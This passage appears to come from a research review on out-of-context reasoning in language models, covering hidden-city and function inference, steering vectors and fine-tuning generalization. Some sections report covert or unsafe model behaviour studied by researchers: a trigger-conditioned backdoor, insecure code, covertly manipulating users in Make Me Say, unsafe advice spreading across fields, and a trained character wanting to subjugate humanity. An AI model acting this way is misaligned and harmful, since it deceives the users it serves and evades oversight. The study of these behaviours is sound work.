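OLMo could use a new fact as a second step even though it had never practiced with that fact. Feng and colleagues think pretraining had already built the mechanism for this. When a model reads a consequence of two facts it already knows, it can predict the text better by learning to combine them. If it reads the consequence before it knows the facts, it can only memorize the consequence.

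They tested this with two invented relations, "dax" and "wug". Each real city had a secret animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Some copies of OLMo trained on the dax statements first, some on the wug statements first, and some on a mixture. All of them learned the training statements. The researchers then taught each copy dax statements about new people and tested it on the matching wug statements. The copies that had trained on wug statements first did much worse than the others. They still improved a little, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

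Feng and colleagues transferred the ability between models. They took the weight change from learning the wug statements after the dax statements and added it to a copy of OLMo that had learned dax statements with the cities reassigned. The average position of the correct animal for the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used the weight change from learning the wug statements alone, it improved only to 8.38.

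In this experiment, the model joined a person's link to a city with the city's link to an animal, though neither link was in the pretraining text. The cities were real, which fits the idea that a familiar bridge entity helps. But the test also used the same cities as the training, so the model had practiced every second step, from city to animal, as Ye and colleagues' account requires. The result doesn't show which of the two conditions mattered.

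Real facts may also differ in how well they support inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates active facts, which a model can use in further inferences, from inert facts, which it can only recall. How easily a linear function could read the facts from the model's vectors before fine-tuning was a better predictor of their later use than recall was. The difference remained after controlling for how often the subjects appeared in text. Correctly answering a question about a fact is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason with it.

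### Two lookups side by side

Some questions need two facts but no bridge entity. For example, to say which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages at once and then compare them. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on such comparisons, using 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each. The models again generalized only after long training, but this time they also correctly compared facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

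Internal measurements suggest this is because the model retrieved both values in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. The difficulty therefore arises when one lookup depends on the result of another, rather than whenever facts are combined. But comparison still takes a lot of training. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether two invented people were born in the same year, it scored 50.8%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

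Wang and colleagues made the comparison task harder by leaving some entities' values out of the training data. For these entities, the data included only comparisons with entities whose values were given. The trained model then had to compare two entities whose values were missing, and it answered correctly 99.3% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in early 2024, scored at most 37.3% with the relevant facts in their prompts, while guessing would score 33.3%. Wang and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had inferred most of the missing values.

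## The hidden city and the unnamed functions: inferring what no document states

Wang and colleagues' small transformers could infer values that no document gave, but only after very long training on data built for that purpose. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether large pretrained models can do the same after ordinary fine-tuning. They worried that if a developer removed dangerous information from a model's training text, the model could still piece it together from hints in other documents.

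They built five tasks, each around something that the training documents imply but don't say.

| Task | Hidden value | What one document gives | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city a label stands for | Its distance or direction from another city | What do people commonly eat there? |
| Functions | The rule a label stands for | One input and its output | What is the function's definition? |
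| Coins | A coin's probability of landing heads | The result of one flip | Is the probability 0.7 or 0.8? |
| Mixture of Functions | Two rules, neither with a label | Three inputs and outputs from one of the rules | Which rules could have produced these? |
| Parity | Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd | What is the value of this variable? |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on all but Functions.

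### Documents and questions from one hidden value

In each task, one procedure, *φ*ᴛ, generates the training documents *D* from the hidden value *z*, and another, *φ*ᴇ, generates the test questions *Q*:

*D* ~ *φ*ᴛ(*z*) and *Q* ~ *φ*ᴇ(*z*).

The documents and questions have only *z* in common, so a model could learn to predict every document and still fail the questions. Many questions also require knowledge from pretraining, such as those about food, which no document about distances mentions.

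The usual baseline, as described earlier, keeps the correct answer but changes the label in the question. If the label *f*₁ stands for the function *x* + 14 and *f*ⱼ for some other function, then

score = P("*x* + 14" | *f*₁), baseline = average of P("*x* + 14" | *f*ⱼ).

A model that always answered with one of the 19 function definitions, but hadn't learned which label goes with which rule, would average 1/19, or about 5%, on both measures. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the researchers used the untrained model as the baseline, in case one option stood out for some other reason, such as being the most famous.

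### How many distances fix a city

If the hidden city is about 9,400 km from Quito, it lies somewhere on a circle around Quito. A second distance, 6,500 km from Nairobi, gives another circle that crosses the first at two points, one in Paris and the other in the ocean far south of Africa. A third distance, about 8,200 km from Beijing, identifies the city as Paris, because the point in the ocean is almost 15,000 km from Beijing.

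The general rule is easiest to see with vectors. Let *p* be the vector of length 1 that points from the center of the Earth toward the hidden city, and let *a*ᵢ be the same for a known city at distance *d*ᵢ. If *R* is the Earth's radius, then

*p* · *a*ᵢ = cos(*d*ᵢ / *R*).

Each distance gives one linear equation in the three coordinates of *p*, so three distances are enough unless the three known cities lie on one great circle, such as the equator. In that case, *p* and its mirror image on the other side of the circle have the same distances to all three cities.

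The actual documents were less precise, because the researchers added random noise of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. A single document in kilometers therefore narrows the city's location only to a ring up to 500 km wide. For the distance from Quito, that ring covers about 4% of the Earth's surface, an area larger than Russia. The documents also used only known cities that were at least 2,000 km from City 50337.

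Together, the documents contain far more information than the task needs. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each, the researchers wrote a distance question and a direction question about each of 500 known cities, each in five wordings. Comparisons among the hidden cities brought the total to 5,045 documents per hidden city, or 25,225 in all. About half of the documents gave compass directions, such as City 50337 being north of Kinshasa, although the paper's abstract describes the documents as consisting only of distances. Even without the directions, errors in 500 noisy distances would largely cancel out, and a good statistical method could locate the city to within roughly 10 km.

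### Naming the city

GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. The food question offered five dishes, one from the right country and four from countries nearby. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. This question takes two hops, from the label to a country and from the country to a dish. As in the experiment with Nadia and Scala, the second fact came from pretraining, and the item linking the two facts was already well learned.

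The models predicted distances to new far-off cities with an average error of 283 km. They did worse on cities less than 2,000 km away, which is odd if "City 50337" had simply become another name for Paris, because GPT-3.5 presumably knew how far Paris is from London. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they were trained on. Even so, the result suggests that predicting distances from a hidden city and naming it are partly separate skills.

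The choice of famous cities also mattered. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The two are around 350 km apart, so those distances were more than enough to distinguish them. The models could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. They seem to have picked the best fit among cities they were already likely to name, rather than working out a position on a map.

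### Nineteen functions

In the Functions task, each function's label was a random string of six letters, and each document gave the function's output for one whole number between −99 and 98. A single pair can fit several functions. If a function turns 19 into 6, it might divide by 3 and round down, or it might subtract 13. A second pair, 30 and 10, rules out subtracting 13. The training set had 96,000 documents, about half of them plain input-output pairs, so each pair appeared around 13 times.

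The models could write working Python definitions for most of the simple functions, although they were never asked to do so in training. They also did well with constants that were probably rare in pretraining, such as the 883 in *x* + 883. They had trouble with more complex rules, which multiplied the input and then added something.

Results varied widely between functions that look equally easy. Models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but essentially never gave a correct definition of *x* + 5. They often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so they had learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including chance and the spelling of the random labels, but don't settle on one.

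Combining functions was harder still. The models beat the baseline by 6% when asked to apply one function and then another, and by 20% when asked to add or subtract two outputs. These gains were modest even though the training data included worked examples of such combinations for eight of the functions. The test used nine of the other eleven, leaving out the two whose only outputs are true and false. No other part of the study gave models practice on a type of test question.

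A model that can define a function may not use that definition to calculate outputs. One of the researchers posted a check of this under Treutlein and colleagues' summary of the paper. Across models and functions, the correlation between defining a function correctly and predicting its outputs beyond the training range was only about 0.16. One model that had learned to multiply by 1.75 gave good outputs within the training range, but its definitions were less accurate and included multiplying by 1.5, 2 and 3.5.

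### Running a function backward

Function inversion seems to be a case where reversal works. The training documents always gave the input before the output, but the test gave a function's label and an output and asked for an input that would produce it. If the label stood for *x* − 1 and the output was −76, the answer was −75. GPT-3.5 could do this for many of the functions, though a model trained only on statements that put a celebrity's name before the description could not go from the description back to the name.

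*Connecting the Dots* gives two reasons why the cases differ. The functions are simple rules, while the celebrity facts are arbitrary links between new things, and the model already learned to invert simple functions in pretraining. So the model doesn't have to retrieve anything backward to invert a function. The label comes first in the documents and also appears in the question, so the model can go from the label to "subtract 1" and then undo that by adding 1. No such rule connects *Abyssal Melodies* to Uriah Hawthorne, so the model can't work out who wrote it from other facts about the title and has to recall the name.

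This explanation is convincing, but an experimenter could test it further by assigning outputs to inputs at random and training the model to memorize them. If the explanation is right, the model should then answer forward questions and fail the inverse ones. The scoring was also generous for some functions, because any input that gives the right output counted as correct. For a function that tests whether a number is even, half of all whole numbers are correct answers.

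The researchers also tested the models on what they called reversals, such as which of five labels stands for *x* + 5 or which hidden city is in France. The models beat the baseline on these too. But the prompt listed the candidate labels, so a model could check each one in the forward direction, as it could in the multiple-choice tests on celebrities.

### Coins and hidden bits

The Coins task tested whether a model can combine pieces of evidence that each reveal almost nothing on their own. Each document reported one flip of one of four coins. Two of the coins were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails to the same degree. In half of the training runs the favored side came up 70% of the time, and in the other half 80%.

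To see how much evidence is needed, compare the number of heads in *n* flips of two coins. With a bias of 0.7, the average is 0.7*n* and the standard deviation is √(0.21*n*). With a bias of 0.8, they are 0.8*n* and √(0.16*n*). The best place to draw the line between the coins is roughly the point that is equally many standard deviations from both averages. That number is

*t* = 0.1√*n* / (√0.21 + √0.16) ≈ 0.117√*n*.

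To be right 90% of the time, *t* must be about 1.28, which gives *n* ≈ 121. The researchers' exact calculation gives 122 flips, and 200 to be right 95% of the time. The models had 1,500 documents about each coin.

When asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8. Those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which coins a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. This shows that the information was in the weights, but not that the models could report it, since half of them preferred the wrong answer.

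Part of the trouble may be that the models learned exaggerated biases. After training on a coin with a bias of 0.8, they predicted the favored side about 97% of the time, and for a bias of 0.7 about 82%. If a model trained on the 0.7 coin gives the bias as 0.8, its answer matches its own predictions quite well. The researchers rescored the answers against these exaggerated biases, but the results were inconclusive. On the question that asked for an exact number, GPT-3.5's score went down while GPT-4's went up.

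The Parity task requires a different kind of combination. If *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* is odd, the four variables have eight possible sets of values, and *A* is 1 in half of them, so the sum alone gives no information about *A*. Knowing all but one of the variables doesn't help to predict the sum either, which makes parity hard to learn in small steps. Sums of four or six variables can't determine the values by themselves, because changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 doesn't affect whether those sums are odd or even. The model needs some sums of five as well.

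GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. It could also use the value in other code, for example to divide it by 3. Both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 also beat the baseline.

The task is a little easier than it looks because the same variable could appear more than once in a sum, and a pair of identical variables doesn't affect whether the sum is odd or even. For example, if *C* + *A* + *A* + *B* + *B* is odd, then *C* is 1. About 18% of the sums of five variables, or about 6% of all the documents, reduce to a single variable in this way. A model needs some reasoning to find the variable's value from one of these documents, but it doesn't need to connect one document with another.

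### A rule with no label

Except in the mixture task, the model can associate what it learns with a label such as "City 50337". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might change the label's internal vector to encode the hidden value, but they doubt it is quite that simple, because the models recognized a label even when a preceding space changed how it was split into tokens. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues examined a strict version of the idea. They trained only the vectors for new symbols, using statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, and then tested conclusions such as *a* < *c*. Performance varied with the complexity of the task.

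In the mixture task, the training documents didn't name the functions. For each training run, the researchers picked two of five simple functions. Each document gave three inputs and their outputs for one of the two, chosen at random, and didn't mention that there was a second function. At test time, the model was given all five functions and had to select the two it had been trained on.

GPT-3.5 did this poorly, though better than the baseline. It also did better than chance at identifying how many functions there were. So a model can learn something about a hidden structure that has no name, but much less reliably. However, the test prompts began with text in the format of the training documents, with the outputs blanked out, and this format may have served as a kind of label.

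A commenter on the researchers' post questioned whether any of this is reasoning. A pretrained model can already talk about the function *x* − 176 if a user mentions it. On this view, fine-tuning only has to connect a new label to that idea, and everything the model then says about the function comes from pretraining. One of the researchers agreed that this could explain the results, but noted that models were much more reliable at predicting the training documents than at answering the other questions. Evidently, a model can make the connection well enough to predict outputs and still be unable to talk about the rule. The objection fits the city results better, because we would expect a preference for Istanbul if training tends to link a label to an idea that is already prominent.

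### The same documents in context

GPT-3 could easily reverse celebrity facts in its context but could not reverse them from its weights. In these tasks, by contrast, fine-tuning on the documents worked better than putting them in context. The researchers put up to 200 relevant training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, without fine-tuning it or letting it write out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity. On the two tasks with functions, it beat the baseline but not the fine-tuned models.

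In Locations, a handful of distances would be enough to identify the city, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation there. Going from 10 documents to 200 also made little or no difference. GPT-4o, a later model, did better on Locations with the documents in context, but it still did worse than a fine-tuned model.

The researchers think it more likely that models learn the hidden value during fine-tuning than that they work it out when someone asks. If fine-tuning stored the documents more or less as they are, the model would have to recall them and then infer the city. But GPT-3.5 couldn't infer the city from 200 documents in its prompt, so it probably couldn't do so from documents it first had to recall. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights a little for each document, and a change that makes the label behave like Paris improves the predictions for thousands of documents at once.

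The argument makes pure recall unlikely, but the weights might still hold a rough summary, such as a region of the world, that the model narrows to a city only when it reads the question. The comparison also favored fine-tuning, which used thousands of documents per city. The researchers chose tasks that suited fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompts.

### Different models and harder tests

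GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old by 2026 standards. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they shared. On three of these it was no better at predicting the training documents, so a closer fit to the data doesn't explain the gain. This suggests that newer models would do better still, but two models with undisclosed designs are not enough to establish a trend. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks they expected to work, and they report that nearly everything they tried did work once they had adjusted the difficulty.

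Whether a model learns a hidden value in a form it can use may depend on how it is fine-tuned, not just on the documents. In a partial replication from 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* repeated Locations and Functions with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Fine-tuning every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. When the researchers fine-tuned just one layer, the model identified the function 3*x* + 2 with high accuracy and Tokyo with some success. They suggest that training a single layer reduces overfitting to the documents, and they trace its effect largely to a single vector added to the model's activity.

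*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a different inference, from a chatbot's behavior to its name. Models learned about three fictitious chatbots from 300 questions and answers describing each one. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors. In the test, the model saw a conversation with replies typical of one chatbot, presented as the model's own, and was asked for its name.

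After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl than it was with no replies. GPT-4o mini showed no clear success with any of the three. GPT-4o did combine the replies with descriptions from its training, but it succeeded only with the name it already favored. Similarly, GPT-3.5 was better at finding cities it already tended to name.

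A second experiment removed the replies from the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o in seven rounds, on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from just over 30% to more than 90%. Only one copy had first learned the descriptions of the chatbots. That copy's own replies reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while the other copy needed all seven. Reading about Axolotl had apparently made it easier to learn to behave like Axolotl. The first copy also called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, but by the sixth it did so less often than before the first round. The researchers can't say whether it had stopped making the inference or had begun to forget the descriptions.

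*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the result on cities. Park trained small transformers from scratch on data about 5,075 real cities. The data contained only numbered labels and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by several, and included no coordinates. A model trained on seven such tasks developed an internal layout that resembled a map of the world.

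Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on one type of question about them at a time. After training on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant degree, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances, even though the distance data contained everything it needed to place Atlantis on its map, since three distances fix a point.

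Adding a second task didn't reliably help. Park expected a model trained on two kinds of question to do as well on any task *i* as the better of the two models trained on one kind:

Impᵢ(*D*ⱼ ∪ *D*ₖ) = max(Impᵢ(*D*ⱼ), Impᵢ(*D*ₖ)),

where Impᵢ is the improvement on task *i* and *D*ⱼ and *D*ₖ are the two sets of training questions. Combinations that included distance fell short of this. A probe trained on ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much after these combinations as after the others. The location in the ocean wasn't to blame, because a model that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city.

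These models are tiny compared with GPT-3.5, and Park presents the link between distance and poor integration as a correlation, without a known mechanism. But distances may have worked for City 50337 because GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and needed only to connect a label to it. Atlantis was new, so the model had to create a place for it on the map.

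## What fine-tuning changes when a model infers something unstated

When a model infers something unstated, fine-tuning might have built new structure, such as a location for Atlantis, or it might have directed the model to a concept it already had, such as Paris. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by limiting what fine-tuning can change. If a model still makes the inference when fine-tuning adjusts only a few thousand numbers, most of the knowledge behind its answers must come from pretraining.

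### Models that describe their own habits

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The training data never mentioned risk, but according to co-author Evans, the model described itself as "risk-loving". This is inductive out-of-context reasoning because each document shows one choice, and the model infers the attitude that all the choices share.

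Of the other models in the study, one learned to write insecure code and could then report that its code was insecure. Another learned to play Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a user to say a certain word without using the word itself or revealing its aim.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned every layer, the models' answers matched the trained habit 100% of the time for risk and 82% of the time for insecure code. In Make Me Say, the rate was 72% when the secret word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

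A model could easily pass many of the questions without knowing anything about itself. One asked whether the model preferred risk or safety and allowed only a one-word answer. If fine-tuning had only made words about risk more probable, the model would still answer "risk". Similarly, one question about the game involved naming a movie with "ring" in its title, which a model primed with that word could easily do.

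*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. This result is harder to explain by a general preference for certain words, which wouldn't produce the right numbers.

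*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models need privileged access to their own internal workings to describe their habits. The risk experiment does not show this, because one change to the model could affect both its choices and its self-descriptions without the model examining itself. Self-descriptions and choices can also change separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a study in which persona prompts changed the self-control that models reported but not the risks they took in a card game.

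### One vector in place of fine-tuning

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal vector while it processes text. If *h* is the internal vector at some layer, *v* the steering vector and *α* its strength, the model continues with

*h′* = *h* + *αv*.

Steering adds the same vector *v* to a model's activations for every input, without changing the weights. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* tested whether fine-tuning on four inductive tasks amounts to adding such a vector.

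The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*. Apart from a scaling factor, the layer then computes

(*W* + *BA*)*x*.

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in *B*, and it limits how many independent directions the added output can have. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so the layer adds *b*(*a* · *x*). The input *x* can change only the size and sign of this addition, which always lies along *b*.

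The adapters in the study had rank 64, so they could have used up to 64 directions. To count the directions used, the researchers recorded what a one-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage of naval history. On the three tasks they checked, these vectors nearly all lay along a single line, so the adapter was doing almost the same thing whether or not the text was related to its training.

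They then removed the adapter and added a constant vector instead, either one extracted from the adapter or one they had trained directly.

| Task | What the model had to infer | Result with a single vector |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Its own attitude to risk | As good as fine-tuning |
| Functions | The rule behind a label | Worked in early layers, less reliably with extracted vectors |
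| Locations | The city behind a label | Some success in a few middle layers |
| Risk with a trigger | That a trigger controls its choices | Failed, as did fine-tuning |

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and Make Me Say. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the trained habit.

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
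| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The third row is less surprising than it looks, since a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector. The last row is better evidence, because no adapter was involved. The vectors were also specific to their tasks. A vector for risk produced the right self-description about code at most 22% of the time, and the vectors for the two habits were close to perpendicular. So the vectors don't seem to switch on one general mechanism for self-description.

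### A constant vector with a conditional effect

The task with a trigger shows that adding a constant vector can produce conditional behavior. The model had to make risky choices when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and safe choices otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples when the same vector was added at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present.

Attention could explain this. At each token, the model computes a query *q* and compares it with a key *k* for every earlier token. The higher the score *q* · *k*, the more information the model copies from that position. A steering vector can change the query to *q* + *r*, which raises the trigger's score by *r* · *k*, where *k* is the trigger's key. If the prompt contains no trigger, there is no such key to match. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working,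 as this explanation predicts.

The model could follow the trigger but couldn't report that it had one, which shows that a model can learn a habit without being able to describe it. Fine-tuning with an adapter failed in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that this inference needs more than one vector.

### Is the vector a pointer to Paris?

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* proposes that the pretrained model already represents the hidden concept and that other parts of the network use this representation for many purposes. Fine-tuning finds a vector that moves the model toward that concept.

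Some of the vectors support this directly. The researchers took a vector from the model trained on safe choices and passed it through the output layer to see which tokens it favored. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet". A vector for Tokyo, however, favored tokens with no recognizable connection to the city.

An obvious way to make a label behave like London is to add London's internal vector minus the label's, and the same method applies to functions. This works well in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from this difference. They also differed a lot from each other across repeated training runs.

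This is a problem for the simplest version of the pointer idea, but perhaps not a serious one, because later layers may respond to only part of the vector. Suppose two trained vectors share a useful part of length 1, and each also has an irrelevant part of length 3 that is perpendicular to everything else. Their cosine similarity is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although they have the same effect. Such irrelevant parts are likely, because training started from random vectors and included nothing to shrink the parts that didn't matter.

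### New symbols in a frozen network

The experiment on new symbols mentioned earlier is a stricter test because it trains only the symbols' vectors and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, an early version of the paper, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) trained these vectors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about whether one symbol equals another, is smaller than it, or is a subset of it. They then asked the models about pairs left out of the training data.

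When Llama was trained only on examples showing that each symbol was smaller than the next, it mostly learned to say yes, because every example had that answer. Its accuracy of at least 97% on more distant pairs was therefore misleading. When the order was reversed, it was right only 1% of the time.

With more varied training data, Llama was right about 61% of the time for symbols two places apart in the order and 90% for symbols nine places apart. It correctly reversed equality statements 62–72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral did no better than chance on those reversals. In the published version, Shaki and colleagues describe the models as mostly better than chance but not consistent on every question.

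It seems odd that distant pairs were easier, since a chain of inferences should get less reliable as it gets longer. But suppose training gives each symbol a position *r* on a line, and the frozen network compares positions, so that

P(*a* < *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ʙ − *r*ₐ))).

If neighboring symbols are 1 apart, the model assigns a 73% probability to *a* coming before its neighbor. The probability rises to 88% for symbols two places apart and to more than 99.9% for nine. The model never follows the chain, because the positions already imply the answer. Training on equalities would instead pull two symbols together, and the small gaps that remain would add up along the chain. Consistent with this, Llama's accuracy on chains of equalities fell from 57% to 45% as the chains got longer.

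The trained vectors give some support to this picture. When plotted in two dimensions, the vectors for ordered symbols lay along a curve much like the one formed by Llama's own vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, and the vectors for equal symbols formed clusters. But these patterns appeared only after averaging ten training runs, so any single run was very noisy.

Shaki and colleagues conclude from the results on equality that the reversal curse is a problem of language, caused by the ambiguity of the word "is". That seems wrong, because models also fail to reverse facts stated with other words or with arrows. A better explanation for the difference is that training on "*a* equals *b*" could adjust the vectors of both symbols, and the test questions name both. The questions also ask only for a yes or no, so the model never has to produce the missing item.

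### Changing an item or learning a step

The same reasoning explains why a model can use a new label in many ways but can't reverse a new fact. As a simplification, let *s* be the vector for an item in the prompt, and let the matrix *M*ₖ stand for what the frozen network does with question *k*, such as which country the item is in or which food is common there. The score for an answer with output vector *y* is

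*y* · *M*ₖ*s*.

If training changes *s* to *s* + *δ*, each of these scores changes by *y* · *M*ₖ*δ*. A shift that makes the label resemble Paris therefore changes the answers about both its country and its food, without training on either separately.

Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" doesn't help the model answer the reverse question, which leaves out his name. Even in the forward direction, the fact answers only one question, because it leads to a title the model has learned nothing else about. By contrast, a model that connects a label to Paris can use everything it has learned about Paris.

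On this account, the reversal curse should also apply to City 50337. A model asked for the code number of Paris, without a list of labels to choose from, should fail. Treutlein and colleagues included the candidate labels in their reversed questions, so they didn't test this prediction.

### Shifts that spread too far

A vector that moves a model toward a general concept may change more than the training data required. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give bird names from the 19th century. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the model then behaved as if it were from the 19th century in general. A narrow rule about birds would have fitted the training data equally well. The broader change may be easier to learn if the model already has a representation of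 text from that period from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can also shift a model's answers broadly without the shift being a sensible inference. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry fine-tuned two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 100 examples each, training one to favor teams from coastal US states and the other to favor teams from the South. He predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both changed their answers to many political questions, but in similar ways and with no clear political lean. Sometimes they couldn't explain their answers, and one justified its support for abortion with a sentence about tacos. The training may simply have taught them to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

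Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more regularity in unsafe advice. They fine-tuned five models on bad answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repair. If *p* is the rate of unsafe answers in the training field and *p′* the rate in another field, their results roughly followed

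Φ⁻¹(*p′*) = *α* + *β*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. When every layer was trained, roughly the same line fit all the models for a given pair of fields. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line.

The slope *β* from medicine to home repair was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If *α* were zero in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 74% of the time with the first slope and 64% with the second. The difference makes sense if an early change passes through more of the existing network and so affects more kinds of answer.

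Steering a 14-billion-parameter model by adding a vector didn't reproduce the pattern. The vector had the most effect in the middle layers, and the slope didn't fall with depth. So fine-tuning for unsafe advice differs in some ways from adding a vector. But Mukherjee and colleagues made their vectors by averaging differences in a fine-tuned model's activity, and vectors trained directly might behave differently.

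How far a change spreads also depends on earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied fine-tuning under a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that gave the model a particular persona. The effects of fine-tuning spread more widely beyond that prompt when earlier training had brought the model's internal representation of the persona closer to that of its default persona.

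### Links that the documents create

If fine-tuning could only select existing concepts, it couldn't connect two that pretraining had left unrelated. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented characters. One, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Another, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The researchers first trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two traits.

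After both stages, models that had learned to prefer owls also preferred acacias, and models that had learned an interest in quantum mechanics sometimes said they wanted to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23–93% of answers. It never appeared after either stage alone, so the documents must have created the link between the traits.

The links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character who had the second trait and a third. Training a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first trait then made it show the third in 64–100% of answers, though no document described those two traits together. The second trait plays much the same role as a bridge entity in a two-hop question.

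Steering toward the first trait also produced the second, but only in models trained on the documents. The second trait still appeared after the researchers removed its direction from the steering vector, at rates of 60–80% with the best settings, so overlap between the two vectors can't fully explain the link.

One of the controls is weaker than it seems. Training the model to prefer cats or eagles rarely made it prefer acacias, which Hahm and colleagues take as evidence that the link is specific to owls. But their instructions for generating the documents also included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal prefers another tree, so the model may have learned this exception directly from the documents.

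### What has to be there already

A steering vector of a few thousand numbers can't contain what GPT-3.5 knows about Paris. If Gemma can identify a hidden city with such a vector, the facts it then uses must be in weights that training didn't change. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) similarly explain broad changes in behavior by existing directions along which a model selects a persona. Choosing one city out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, so fine-tuning has little to add. This deflationary reading fits the results on cities and risk well.

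The model may still have inferred something, because training had to combine the evidence from many documents. Shaki and colleagues conclude from their trained vectors that the core of the reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers.

One shift could give both the right country and the right food only if pretraining had connected them to a common representation of the city, so the concept that training finds must also have some structure. A lookup table with many facts stored under a single key for Paris would be enough, even without a map of where Paris is.

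Fine-tuning had to do more than select an existing concept for the ordered symbols, because Llama had not learned them in pretraining. Llama needed a way of comparing items that also worked for new ones, although it may have reused the positions of numbers it had already learned. Fine-tuning also did more than select a concept in the experiments with Acaciawl and Quanquer, because it had to form new links between familiar traits.

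## Learned associations that yield true and false inferences

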